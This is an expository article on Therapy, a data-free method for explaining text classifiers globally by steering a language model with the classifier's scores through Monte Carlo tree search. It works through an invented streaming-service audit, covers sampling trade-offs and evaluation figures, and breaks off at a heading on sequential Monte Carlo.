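# Explaining a text classifier globally with cooperative text generation

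## What is being explained, and when generated text is needed

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and not spam. For a text x and a class c, it computes a probability D(c | x), and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Developers train classifiers on labelled examples, and a modern trained classifier is a large set of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers in explainable AI try to work out what such a model bases its labels on. Many of their methods make small changes to existing texts and record how the output changes. Another approach, which needs no existing texts, uses the classifier's scores to steer a language model while it generates text, so that the classifier puts the results in a chosen class. This is called cooperative generation. The words that distinguish these texts from those of the other classes are then used to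 explain the classifier. *Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong* (Chaffin and Delaunay, 2023) turned this idea into an explanation method called Therapy.

Suppose a streaming service has trained a classifier on its subscribers' private messages. The classifier gives each film review a probability of being positive, and the service uses these probabilities to decide which films to recommend. An outside auditor wants to know what the classifier bases its scores on. The service will not share the confidential messages or the model's parameters, so the auditor can only send the classifier texts and read the scores it returns.

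The case is invented, but the auditor's level of access is common. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what auditors of AI systems need to see, calls it black-box access and argues that every audit should have at least that much. It lets auditors choose the inputs, so they can test situations that have not come up yet. White-box access adds the weights and source code but typically not the training data, so the auditor's main difficulty would remain even then. Queries can also cost money, as *Lost in Moderation* (2025) points out about commercial services that filter hateful posts. Some interfaces return only a label, the situation *Label Forensics* (2025) addresses. The streaming service's auditor also sees scores, which Therapy needs to steer text generation.

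### Decision rules, surrogates and fidelity

The auditor is after the classifier's decision rule: the way its output depends on features of the text, as learned, whether or not that dependence suits the task. In the simplest text classifiers anyone can read the rule off directly. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use one as their running example, a logistic regression over word counts. The model holds one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words in the text, and turns the sum z into a probability:

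D(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that "spielberg" has weight +1.2, "boring" has −1.0 and every other word has 0 (these numbers are made up). Then "a boring film" has z = −1.0 and a probability of 0.27, while "a boring Spielberg film" has z = 0.2 and a probability of 0.55. Adding the director's name changes the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

A feature like this one is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for the label. The Spielberg example comes from Wang and Culotta, who fitted such a model to sentences from film reviews. Among the words with large positive weights they found "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". "Seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure". They count a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect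 it to help determine the label, and they left that judgement to human annotators. Any audit needs a person to make the same judgement, because an explanation method can show that "spielberg" affects the output but not whether it should.

Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss spurious features because test data usually come from the same source as training data and contain the same coincidences. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the result a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. So high accuracy reported by the streaming service would not answer the auditor's question.

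If the service uses a neural network, it has no list of word weights to give the auditor. The auditor can instead fit a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the classifier. The logistic regression above would be a surrogate if the auditor trained it on the classifier's labels instead of labels from people. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of texts on which it gives the same label as the classifier, so agreement on 90 out of 100 texts means a fidelity of 90%.

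A surrogate's fidelity is how often it agrees with the classifier, which is easy to confuse with its accuracy, how often it is correct. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported both for Trepan, a 1996 algorithm that queries a neural network and builds a decision tree (a branching series of tests) to imitate it. On heart disease data, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases and the tree in 81.8%, and the two agreed in 94.1%. On data about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree was right in 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7%. A surrogate that corrects the classifier's mistakes is useful to someone who wants good predictions, but it is a defect for an auditor because it hides those mistakes.

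### Explaining one text or a whole domain

The auditor could ask why one review got a score of 0.55, or what makes the classifier rate reviews as positive in general. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, call an answer to the first question a local explanation and an answer to the second a global one. "Global" needs some limit when the inputs are texts, because the auditor has little reason to care how a review classifier treats random strings of letters. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives a more workable definition: a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a wider region of possible inputs, independently of any single input. For the auditor, that region might be film reviews in English.

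A feature can explain a single decision without explaining the model's decisions overall. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides on loans. Income may adequately explain the decision for one applicant, in the sense that other people with the same income would probably get the same decision whatever their age. But income may explain little across all applicants if the decisions depend on combinations of features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the local method LIME, notes more generally that features that matter globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa.

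Local explanations are popular partly because they are easier to get right. A classifier's boundary between positive and negative may bend in complicated ways, but a short enough stretch of it looks nearly straight. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses this to explain why a linear surrogate can reach high fidelity in a small region but not over the whole space. A global surrogate simple enough to read will therefore usually disagree with the classifier on some texts. The auditor accepts these errors in return for an explanation that applies beyond a single review.

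Explanations also take different forms, which Bodria and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "the movie is not that bad". Word highlighting scores each word's contribution to the label. A prototype is a typical example of the class, here a text containing "not bad" for the positive class. A counterfactual is a similar text with the opposite label, here "the movie is that bad". Word scores are compact and can be added up over thousands of texts, but they separate "not" from "bad". Example texts keep the phrase whole, but the reader has to guess which part of it mattered.

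Therapy yields both a word list and generated texts. For negative Amazon reviews, the word list that Chaffin and Delaunay print begins with "don", "money", "bad", "doesn" and "didn", where "don" is "don't" after the software has split it at the apostrophe. It is hard to tell from the list why "money" counts as negative. In one of the generated texts, the writer complains about something that does not work on their phone and doubts that a refund is possible, which suggests an answer.

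### Reasons for not starting from existing texts

LIME and SHAP, the two most widely used methods of local attribution (scoring the words of a given text by their effect on the output), need input texts. Chaffin and Delaunay give three reasons for avoiding this requirement. First, texts may be unavailable because of confidentiality or privacy. Second, even when texts are available, it is difficult to choose ones that represent the classifier or the texts it will receive in use. Third, an explanation based on one text applies only to that text and similar ones, which are a very small part of the classifier's possible inputs.

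A complete lack of texts is probably rare for something like film reviews, since the auditor can collect public ones. But public reviews may not contain what the classifier learned from the private messages. If none of them mentions Spielberg, hiding or deleting words in them will never reveal that the name matters. Chaffin and Delaunay make this argument about biases too subtle to appear in the available data, and it seems to be the strongest part of their case. The objection about narrow surroundings is weaker, because one can pool many local explanations, as a variant of LIME does with texts selected for the broadest coverage. But the pooled explanations are still limited to the selected texts, and selecting suitable ones remains difficult.

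Generation is therefore unnecessary when the right texts are available. Chaffin and Delaunay acknowledge this, reporting that SHAP gave better explanations than Therapy when they supplied SHAP with test texts from the classifier's own dataset.

### Where the texts come from instead

An auditor without texts has to make some up. For other kinds of input, this is fairly simple. Trepan draws a random value for each feature, though it uses the training data to learn which values are common. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the auditor was a language model that sent arrays of inputs to medical models and read the predictions, with no access to weights or files. Drawing words independently doesn't work, because it gives strings like "of Spielberg the were dull". A classifier will score such a string, but no subscriber would write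 it, so the score is little evidence of how the classifier treats reviews.

A language model supplies the missing constraint. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The chain rule of probability multiplies these into a probability for the text as a whole:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

and so on to the last token. Suppose that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as a first token, "film" 0.01 after "The", "was" 0.2 after "The film", and "dull" 0.004 after "The film was". Then "The film was dull" has p(x) = 0.0000004. That looks tiny, but only comparisons matter. If "of" has a probability of 0.00001 in the last position, "The film was of" comes out 400 times less probable. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Large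 language models approximate the distribution of their training texts well, so a high p(x) goes with a plausible text.

The distribution p(x) does not depend on the classifier. Cooperative generation combines p(x) with D(c | x) to produce texts that are plausible and that the classifier assigns to class c with high probability.

The phrase "no input data" therefore means no data from the auditor. The language model's own training data still limit what an audit can find, as a collection of reviews would, although the limits are far wider. Chaffin and Delaunay accept that the language model sets the domain of the explanation, and they recommend one close to the texts that the classifier will handle. Methods for related problems have the same limit. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) explains image classifiers without training data by generating images that strongly activate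 a chosen class. *ProDG* (2026), which presents another data-free method for images, warns that generation may fail when a concept lies outside what the generating model has learned. *Label Forensics* supplements its language model with a collection of harmful sentences because the model alone has difficulty producing such text.

### Therapy in outline

The procedure has three steps.

1. Generate texts for each class. The classifier's scores guide the language model through a tree search, which tries out continuations before settling on the next token. Chaffin and Delaunay generated 3,000 texts per class.
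2. Fit a readable model to the generated texts. Theirs is a logistic regression that predicts from the words of a text which class it belongs to, and its weights are the explanation.
3. Check the result. Chaffin and Delaunay did this with a glass-box classifier, one whose true weights they knew and withheld from the method. The streaming service's auditor has no true weights to compare with, but can still send new texts, with and without a suspicious word, and see whether the score moves.

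The method is model-agnostic, meaning that it treats the classifier as a black box. It is called Therapy because the language model questions the classifier as a therapist questions a patient, and may in time discover something pathological, such as a bias. Chaffin and Delaunay claim that Therapy was the first global, model-agnostic explanation method for text to need no input data. Trepan was also global and worked through queries, but it required the training set, so it does not contradict their claim.

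Chaffin and Delaunay first presented Therapy in French, at the CORIA-TALN conference in Paris in June 2023, with a link to public code. The English version appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop in Singapore in December 2023. It added a comparison with an unguided baseline, in which the language model writes texts on its own and the classifier labels them afterwards.

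## Generating texts that the classifier assigns to a chosen class

The streaming service's auditor can get p(x) from a language model and D(c | x) from the classifier. To generate texts of a chosen class, the auditor needs a third quantity: the probability of a text given that it belongs to class c, written p(x | c). Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of the other two:

p(x | c) = p(x) × D(c | x) / p(c)

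Here p(c) is the share of class c among everything the language model might write. It is the same for every text, so it makes no difference when one compares texts, and the target simplifies to

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) × D(c | x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For example, "The film was" has a probability of 0.0001 as an opening. Suppose that the language model continues with "great" in 20% of cases and with "boring" in 10%, and that the classifier gives the two sentences positive probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03. The products are 0.00002 × 0.95 = 0.000019 and 0.00001 × 0.03 = 0.0000003, so the first sentence is about 63 times as probable as the second among positive texts. For the negative class, "The film was boring" comes out about ten times as probable.

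Bayes' rule requires the true probability that a text is positive, but D(c | x) is only the classifier's estimate. If the classifier has learned to treat the name "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review, texts that mention him become more probable under the positive target, whether or not they praise the film. An auditor wants to find such associations, although they would be a problem for someone who only wanted positive reviews.

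### The number of texts and the trouble with unfinished ones

There are too many possible texts to compute the product for each one and pick the best. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴ texts of four tokens, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. Scoring them all at a million texts per second would take about 200,000 years. The number of possible 98-token reviews has about 460 digits.

A language model writes a text one token at a time. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), a paper on text generators trained together with a classifier, points out that a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once, while a classifier scores one text per query. Using the classifier to check every candidate for a single position would therefore take 50,000 queries.

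A more serious problem is that the classifier's scores on unfinished texts can be misleading. "I expected to hate this film" may look negative, although the next words could be "but I loved every minute". Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2021), in *Generating texts under constraint through discriminator-guided MCTS*, argue that the meaning of a word is often clear only once its context is complete, so the scores may be trustworthy only when a text is nearly finished. If the generator uses these scores to choose each token, early errors push the text further and further from the chosen class. The generator can also reach a point where every continuation scores badly and it can't take back an earlier word.

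The right score for an unfinished text would be an average over its possible endings:

V(beginning) = Σ p(ending | beginning) × D(c | beginning + ending)

The sum runs over all endings, each weighted by how likely the language model is to write it. If the auditor could compute V, picking each token with a probability proportional to p(token) × V(text so far + token) would produce each text x with probability exactly p(x | c). But the sum has far too many terms to compute, so the auditor can only try some endings and estimate V from those.

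### Monte Carlo tree search

Game programs face a similar difficulty, since the value of a chess move often becomes clear only many moves later. Monte Carlo tree search plays out a limited number of continuations, most of them from promising moves. Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2022) adapted the algorithm to text in *PPL-MCTS*. The name stands for "Plug and Play Language – Monte Carlo Tree Search", because the method works with any classifier and any language model that writes token by token. Therapy uses their code with the classifier it is explaining.

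The tree's root is the text written so far. Each child node adds one token to its parent's text, so a path down from the root gives a continuation. To choose the next token, the algorithm repeats four steps a fixed number of times.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, move to the child with the highest selection score, then to that child's best child, and so on until reaching a node that has no children yet.
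2. **Expansion.** If the text at this node isn't finished, ask the language model for the probabilities of the next token and add the candidates as children.
3. **Roll-out.** Pick one of the new children at random according to these probabilities, and let the language model continue writing until the text ends. This step is also known as simulation.
4. **Back-propagation.** Have the classifier score the finished text, and add the result to the record of every node on the path back to the root.

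The selection score of a token is

s/n + c_puct × p(token) × √N / (1 + n)

where

- n is the number of times the search has gone through this token,
- s is the sum of the classifier scores that came back from those visits, so that s/n is their mean,
- N is the number of times the search has gone through the parent node,
- p(token) is the language model's probability for the token, given the text before it,
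- c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

(Chaffin and colleagues describe s itself as an average, but s/n is the mean score only if s is a sum.)

The first term favours tokens that have led to high scores so far. The second term favours tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows, so further visits to a token depend increasingly on its scores. An older formula, which Chaffin and colleagues also give, has √(ln N / n) in the second term and ignores the language model. That term is infinite when n = 0, so the search would have to try every token once before returning to any. With 50 repetitions and 50,000 tokens to choose from, the search would never get past the first token of the text.

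Implementations also differ in how they pass scores back up the tree. PPL-MCTS averages them, while *To Beam Or Not To Beam* keeps the maximum, on the grounds that the classifier is more accurate on longer texts. Its classifier distinguishes human from machine writing, and if it judges a long text to be human, the opening must have been acceptable too, even if other continuations scored badly. For a review classifier, the average is closer to V because it rates an opening by its typical ending rather than its most positive known ending.

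### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "The film was", the target is the positive class, c_puct is 5, and the search has made ten visits. All the numbers are invented.

| Next token | p(token) | n | Mean score s/n | Exploration term | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.69 |
| long | 0.5 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| boring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

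For "great", the exploration term is 5 × 0.2 × √10 / (1 + 3) = 0.79. The language model gives "long" a much higher probability, so the search has visited it most often, although its scores are mediocre because a long film can be good or bad. The search has visited "boring" once, and the score was low.

The eleventh visit goes to "great". Suppose the roll-out produces "The film was great but the ending let it down" and the classifier gives it 0.7. The mean for "great" falls to (0.9 × 3 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.85 and its selection score falls to 1.51. The score for "long" rises to 1.68 because N has grown while its own n has not, so the next visit goes to "long".

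Suppose the search had stopped after ten visits. PPL-MCTS would choose "long", the most-played token (the one with the highest n), while Therapy would choose "great", the token with the highest mean score. Chaffin and Delaunay explain that they use the mean score because they want texts as stereotypical of the class as possible, whereas the most-played token stays closer to what the language model would have written anyway.

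If the three means in the table stayed fixed, "long" would still lead after 50 visits, with 24 to 23 for "great" and 3 for "boring". "Great" would take the lead only at around 60 visits.

Therapy's rule also has a weakness, because a mean based on few visits is unreliable. A token with a single roll-out that happened to score 0.97 would beat "great", which has a mean of 0.9 over three visits. The number of visits is more stable, since a token doesn't collect many of them by luck. For texts written without any given context, *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses a third rule to keep the texts diverse. It draws the token at random in proportion to its visits, which would give "long" a 60% chance here. An experiment would be needed to show how much the choice between the first two rules changes Therapy's explanations.

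The search can also miss rare words. An untried token has no mean score, and if this is counted as zero, the search can select the token only through the exploration term. In the run of 50 visits above, that would require a probability of at least about 3.4%. "Dull", at 0.4%, would never be visited, however strongly it affects the classifier's output. The search would also miss any spurious feature to which the language model assigns too low a probability at that point, although it may try a name such as "Spielberg" elsewhere, for instance after "directed by Steven". A higher c_puct lowers the threshold.

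### The exponent α and the repetition penalty

Chaffin and colleagues add a parameter α, between 0 and 1, that shifts the balance between the classifier and the language model. The score of a finished text becomes

D(c | x)^α × p(x)^(1 − α)

At α = 0.5, texts rank in the same order as under the Bayes target. At α = 1, p(x) drops out, leaving only the classifier's score. PPL-MCTS's main experiments and Therapy both use α = 1. The language model still influences the search through p(token) in the selection score and through the roll-outs, so the texts remain readable. The search looks for texts with a high D(c | x) among those that the language model makes easy to reach, and these may not occur in the proportions given by p(x | c).

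Setting α this high keeps the language model's probability from outweighing the classifier's. Suppose two reviews each have 98 tokens, with a typical token probability of 0.25 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Over 98 tokens, that difference makes the first review about three billion times as probable as the second under the language model. If the classifier gives the first a positive probability of 0.05 and the second 0.95, the second is ahead by a factor of only 19, so a search for the highest product of the two probabilities would pick the negative review. With α = 0.98, the language model's factor shrinks to about 1.5 and the classifier's stays near 18, so the search picks the positive review.

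Chaffin and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied α on English Amazon reviews, using a simpler method than tree search. The results hardly changed for α below 0.98. Between 0.98 and 1, the share of texts in the chosen class rose steadily with α, and the texts became less typical of ordinary reviews.

The repetition penalty deals with a different problem. In early experiments, PPL-MCTS kept producing repetitive patterns, because a likely text with a high classifier score would dominate the search. Chaffin and colleagues borrowed a remedy from *CTRL* (2019), the paper on a language model of that name. A language model first computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each token, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

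p(token i) = exp(z_i / (τ × I_i)) / Σ_v exp(z_v / (τ × I_v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At τ = 1.2, "long" would be 2.1 times as likely as "great" instead of 2.5 times. I is 1 for new tokens and a larger number, the penalty, for tokens that already occur in the text. *CTRL* recommends a penalty of about 1.2 when the model always takes its most probable token.

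Dividing by a penalty of 1.2 turns a logit of 3 into 2.5, which makes the token less likely, as intended. But it turns a logit of −3 into −2.5, which makes the token more likely. According to Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, a user reported this mistake in 2019 to Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use to run language models. The accepted fix was to multiply negative logits by the penalty instead of dividing them, so that a logit of −3 becomes −3.6. According to *PPL MCTS*, the page for the method's code, the program uses Hugging Face's version of the penalty, so it should not have the error in the printed formula.

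The fix is also flawed because it treats positive and negative logits differently, although the position of zero is arbitrary: adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Hollows ran five models with a penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted, and 58% to 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs. A penalty of 1.2 may therefore differ in strength between PPL-MCTS's experiments, which used GPT-2 models, and Therapy's, which used OPT-125m, another small language model.

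This matters somewhat more for an explanation made of words than for ordinary text generation, because the penalty also discourages repeating words that the classifier rewards. *LZ Penalty* (2025) notes that recent frontier chat models largely do without a repetition penalty. Switching to such a model might not let the auditor drop the penalty, because part of the repetition in PPL-MCTS comes from the search.

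### Therapy's settings and their cost

Therapy's published settings are c_puct = 5, a temperature of 1.2, 50 iterations per token, a repetition penalty of 1.2 and α = 1. The last three match those in PPL-MCTS. The c_puct and temperature values encourage exploration and bring out the most stereotypical words. Both help with rare words, since a higher temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens and a higher c_puct gives them more weight in the selection score.

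The choice seems to reduce text quality only slightly. Chaffin and colleagues tried twelve combinations of c_puct and temperature, and c_puct = 3 with a temperature of 1.0 did best on all their datasets, though narrowly. On English Amazon reviews, an independent classifier put 97% of the texts in the intended class with these values and 96% with those Therapy later adopted. However, Chaffin and colleagues selected the most-played token, so the result may not apply exactly to Therapy's rule.

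If each iteration sends one text to the classifier, a review of 98 tokens takes 50 × 98 = 4,900 queries. At that length, generating 3,000 reviews for each of two classes would take about 29 million queries. Researchers can do this if they run the classifier on their own machine, but it may be too expensive for an auditor who pays per query. *PPL MCTS* describes a large speed-up for classifiers that read from left to right, where the program can store intermediate results and reuse them as the text grows. The streaming service's auditor can't do this because it requires access to the classifier's internals.

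### How well the search worked in 2022

Chaffin and colleagues tested PPL-MCTS on three datasets: Amazon reviews in English, Amazon reviews in French, and English tweets labelled by emotion. They split each dataset into two parts. They used one part to train the guiding classifier and to adapt the language model, a small GPT-2 or its French counterpart, to the dataset. They used the other part to train a separate classifier and language model for evaluation. Each method generated 900 texts per dataset, starting from a review's title or the first few tokens of a text. They then computed three metrics on the generated texts.

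- **Accuracy** is the share of texts that the independent classifier puts in the intended class.
- **Perplexity** measures how surprising the independent language model finds the texts. Formally, it is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token)) for a text of T tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to guess among five equally likely tokens. Low values indicate text typical of the dataset.
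- **Self-BLEU** measures how much the texts resemble one another. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in a text also occur in a set of reference texts. For Self-BLEU, the references are the method's other texts, so a low value means high diversity.

They compared tree search with several alternatives. In re-ranking, the language model generates a batch of complete texts and the classifier picks the best. The table gives two variants of re-ranking. One samples 50 texts freely, and the other produces 10 by beam sampling, which extends several candidates in parallel and keeps the most probable. GeDi steers generation with a small language model trained on labelled texts, and PPLM alters the language model's internal state during generation. Each cell gives accuracy, perplexity and Self-BLEU, in that order.

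| Method | English reviews | Emotion tweets | French reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (PPL-MCTS) | 0.97 / 5.69 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 4.82 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 4.98 / 0.54 |
| Re-ranking, free sampling | 0.99 / 16.5 / 0.17 | 0.87 / 11.7 / 0.13 | 0.92 / 14.3 / 0.12 |
| Re-ranking, beam sampling | 0.97 / 3.82 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 3.88 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 3.91 / 0.67 |
| GeDi | 0.96 / 5.16 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 5.57 / 0.68 | 0.94 / 7.99 / 0.40 |
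| PPLM | 0.89 / 2.84 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 7.31 / 0.19 | 0.79 / 8.30 / 0.23 |

The GeDi figures are for the version trained with an additional classification objective. Without it, GeDi's accuracy on the tweets drops to 0.54.

Tree search performs acceptably on every measure, though it is not the best on all of them. Re-ranking with free sampling matches or beats its accuracy on all three datasets and produces far more varied texts, but with two to three times the perplexity. GeDi is about as good as tree search overall, but it uses its own small language model as the guide. An auditor who used GeDi would therefore learn what that model associates with each class, which may differ from what the streaming service's classifier associates with it.

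Three French-speaking colleagues of the researchers rated 50 French reviews per method from 1 to 5 for how well the text matched the intended class and for readability. PPL-MCTS scored 4.43 for class and 4.05 for readability, almost the same as GeDi with 4.46 and 4.19. PPLM scored 3.74 and 3.12. Re-ranking with free sampling scored 4.00 for class but only 2.83 for readability, so its high perplexity did reflect badly written texts.

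Accuracy here means agreement with a second, independent classifier, which is sensible if the goal is to write positive reviews. For an auditor, however, the most informative texts could be those that only the guiding classifier rates as positive, because they may show that it has learned something peculiar. Diversity also matters more to an auditor than to someone who wants polished prose, since more varied texts contain more of the words that might affect the classifier's output. Re-ranking therefore looks like a serious competitor for auditing, especially as it needs only 50 queries per text. But it can only choose among texts that the language model wrote without guidance, so it can't reveal a feature that appears in none of the 50.

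The models in this test were small even by the standards of 2022, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to what current language models would achieve. The finding on roll-outs is probably more durable. Because finishing every text is slow, Chaffin and colleagues used full roll-outs only for the tweets. For the reviews, they had the classifier score the unfinished text directly, which loses much of the look-ahead that motivated the tree search. They then measured the loss on the French reviews by rolling out a fixed number of tokens. With 10 tokens, accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.95, while perplexity and Self-BLEU barely changed. Five tokens were enough to match GeDi, and beyond that the gains soon levelled off. The language model generates these extra tokens, and the classifier still scores one text per iteration, so an auditor charged per classifier query could add short roll-outs at no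 extra charge.

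## Choosing the language model and the way of sampling

Tree search only tries tokens that are reasonably likely under the language model, so the choice of language model limits what an audit can find. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but a feature that appears once in a million texts will probably be missing from a sample of a few thousand. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one film review in 200 mentions Spielberg but only one general web text in 20,000 does. About 15 of 3,000 texts from a model that writes film reviews would then mention him, while there is an 86% chance that none of 3,000 texts from a general model would. The classifier's guidance can make such a word more frequent only after the search has tried it.

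### A general model or a fitted one

Chaffin and Delaunay recommend a language model close to the texts that the classifier will handle. But they used a general one, OPT-125m, for both their product-review and news classifiers, to show that Therapy works without a tailored model.

The example texts show the mismatch. One text for the positive class of the review classifier praises a subreddit, a discussion board on the website Reddit. Another expresses happiness that a game gets a new character every week. For the science and technology class of the news classifier, OPT-125m generated an announcement of a game for the PlayStation 5, a console that didn't exist when the news dataset came out in 2015. These texts are evidence of how the classifiers treat forum posts and recent games news, which may differ from how they treat the texts they were trained on. The word list for positive reviews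 includes "works" and "easy", as one would expect from satisfied customers, but also "friends", "world" and "family". Those words may raise the classifier's score for the positive class, or OPT-125m may just use them a lot in cheerful posts.

In the PPL-MCTS experiments, Chaffin and colleagues used a language model fitted to Amazon reviews instead. Given the title "The Revenge of making a good Halloween film", the search generated two texts that could pass for customer reviews, a negative one that calls the film a waste of time and a positive one that praises the acting and special effects.

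The streaming service's auditor can't train a language model on the confidential messages, but could train one on public film reviews. This might not work better than using a general model. The classifier was trained on private messages, so it may have learned patterns specific to them, such as treating "lol" as a sign of a positive opinion. A model trained on published reviews would rarely produce "lol", while a general model that tends to generate forum posts might. Using both models would be safer, since a word that gets a high weight with both is less likely to reflect a quirk of either.

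Data-free explanations of images have the same limit, which *ProDG* calls generative prior bias. The method generates images with FLUX.1-schnell, a general image model, starting with prompts that name the classes. According to the paper, specialised domains therefore require a specialised image model. *ProDG* doesn't measure how serious the problem is. It gives healthcare as a reason for wanting data-free methods, but its tests use birds, dogs, cars and the general image collection ImageNet, all of which a general image model should handle well. The remedy also works only if somebody has already trained a suitable model, because the auditor lacks the kind of data needed to train one.

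### Typical texts and extreme texts

Chaffin and Delaunay write that texts from cooperative generation follow the distribution p(x) × D(c | x). Taken literally, this means that the probability of generating a text is proportional to that product.

| Text | p(x) | D(positive \| x) | Product | Share under exact sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was fine, I suppose" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 50% |
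| "I loved every minute" | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.351 | 49% |
| "Spielberg at his best" | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 1% |

Out of 3,000 exact samples, about 1,500 would be the lukewarm text and 42 would mention Spielberg. Searching for the highest product would return only the lukewarm text, and searching for the highest D would return only the Spielberg text.

Because Therapy sets α = 1 and prefers the token with the highest mean score, it is much closer to a search for the highest D. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) also describes finding high-scoring texts as the goal of tree search. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* represents the output of a search from a given context as a distribution with all the probability on a single text. Therapy's roll-outs are random, so repeated runs can produce different texts, but nothing makes those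 texts appear in proportion to p(x) × D(c | x).

With its published settings, Therapy would not find the most extreme text in this example either. If we treat each text as a single token and set c_puct = 5, the exploration term for the Spielberg text is only 5 × 0.01 × √50 = 0.35 after 50 visits, well below the selection scores of the other two. The search would try it only after more than 400 visits. After 50 visits, Therapy would return "I loved every minute", the better of the two texts it has tried.

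Liu and colleagues changed the search to give untried tokens the estimated value of the text so far instead of zero, because the zeros severely suppressed exploration in early experiments. In the example, a starting value of 0.72, the average score of the language model's texts, would bring the first visit to the Spielberg text forward to a little over 100, which is still beyond Therapy's budget.

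An auditor can use exact samples to study the classifier's typical behaviour. Because the texts occur in the right proportions, the auditor can estimate how often a feature matters, at least for text like the language model's. The 42 Spielberg texts would suggest a real but minor effect. Extreme texts are better for discovering what the classifier scores highest, including things that plausible texts rarely contain. But an auditor could not tell from 3,000 copies of "Spielberg at his best" how common the feature is, or whether "Spielberg" or "best" caused the score.

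Searching for texts with high scores also leaves out those with middling scores. Chaffin and Delaunay regard this as an advantage because texts that mix features of several classes can mislead the linear model. But an auditor who cares about reviews that barely count as positive needs to look at the middling texts.

### Exact samples are often cheap

Generating exact samples token by token is difficult because it requires V, the average score over all possible endings. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves a related hardness result for a much simpler condition than a classifier's approval, that the text ends after exactly L tokens. The proof uses an artificial language model that first writes m random bits, which represent a true-or-false assignment for the m variables of a logical formula. The text ends at the next step if the assignment makes the formula true,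 and one step later otherwise. The probability of the earlier ending, multiplied by 2^m, is therefore the number of assignments that make the formula true. Counting these assignments is the standard example of a #P-hard problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is a worst-case result, so a real language model might be easier to handle, but an efficient method that works for all models is unlikely.

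An auditor who is willing to discard texts can avoid the problem simply by using rejection sampling. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes this as an existing exact method in which the language model writes complete texts and those that violate a constraint are discarded. The paper deals with hard constraints, which a text either satisfies or doesn't. One of its applications, generating varied test files that exercise as many different parts of a database program as possible, is close to an auditor's work. To use a classifier's scores instead of a hard constraint, the auditor keeps each text with probability D(c | x), so "It was fine, I suppose" would be kept in 60% of cases and "I loved every minute" in 90%. The kept texts are distributed exactly in proportion to p(x) × D(c | x).

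Rejection sampling needs 1/p(c) queries on average for each text it keeps, where p(c) is the share of the language model's texts that belong to class c. If half the texts are positive, it needs two queries. Tree search needs 4,900 for a 98-token review, so rejection sampling uses fewer queries unless the class makes up less than about one text in 4,900.

An auditor can sample from p(x) × D(c | x) without guiding the generation, by giving each unguided text a random label, positive with probability D(positive | x) and negative otherwise. The texts labelled positive are then exact samples for the positive class, and the others for the negative class. Chaffin and Delaunay's unguided baseline comes close to this. The main difference is presumably that the baseline gives each text its most probable label, which hardly matters when the classifier is confident. If Therapy's explanations are better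 than the baseline's, the likely reason is that its texts depart from p(x) × D(c | x), the distribution they are claimed to follow.

One can also measure the departure. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare generated texts with a target distribution:

KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) / π(x))

Here q is the distribution of the generated texts and π is the target. The divergence is zero only if the two are identical. In the three-text example, it is 0.02 for the language model without guidance, 0.72 for always returning "I loved every minute" and 4.28 for always returning the Spielberg text. The paper also measures the divergence with q and π swapped, which is infinite for both kinds of search because they never produce the other texts. In practice, there are too many possible texts to compute this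 sum, so the paper uses upper and lower bounds.

### Reweighting and sequential Monte Carlo

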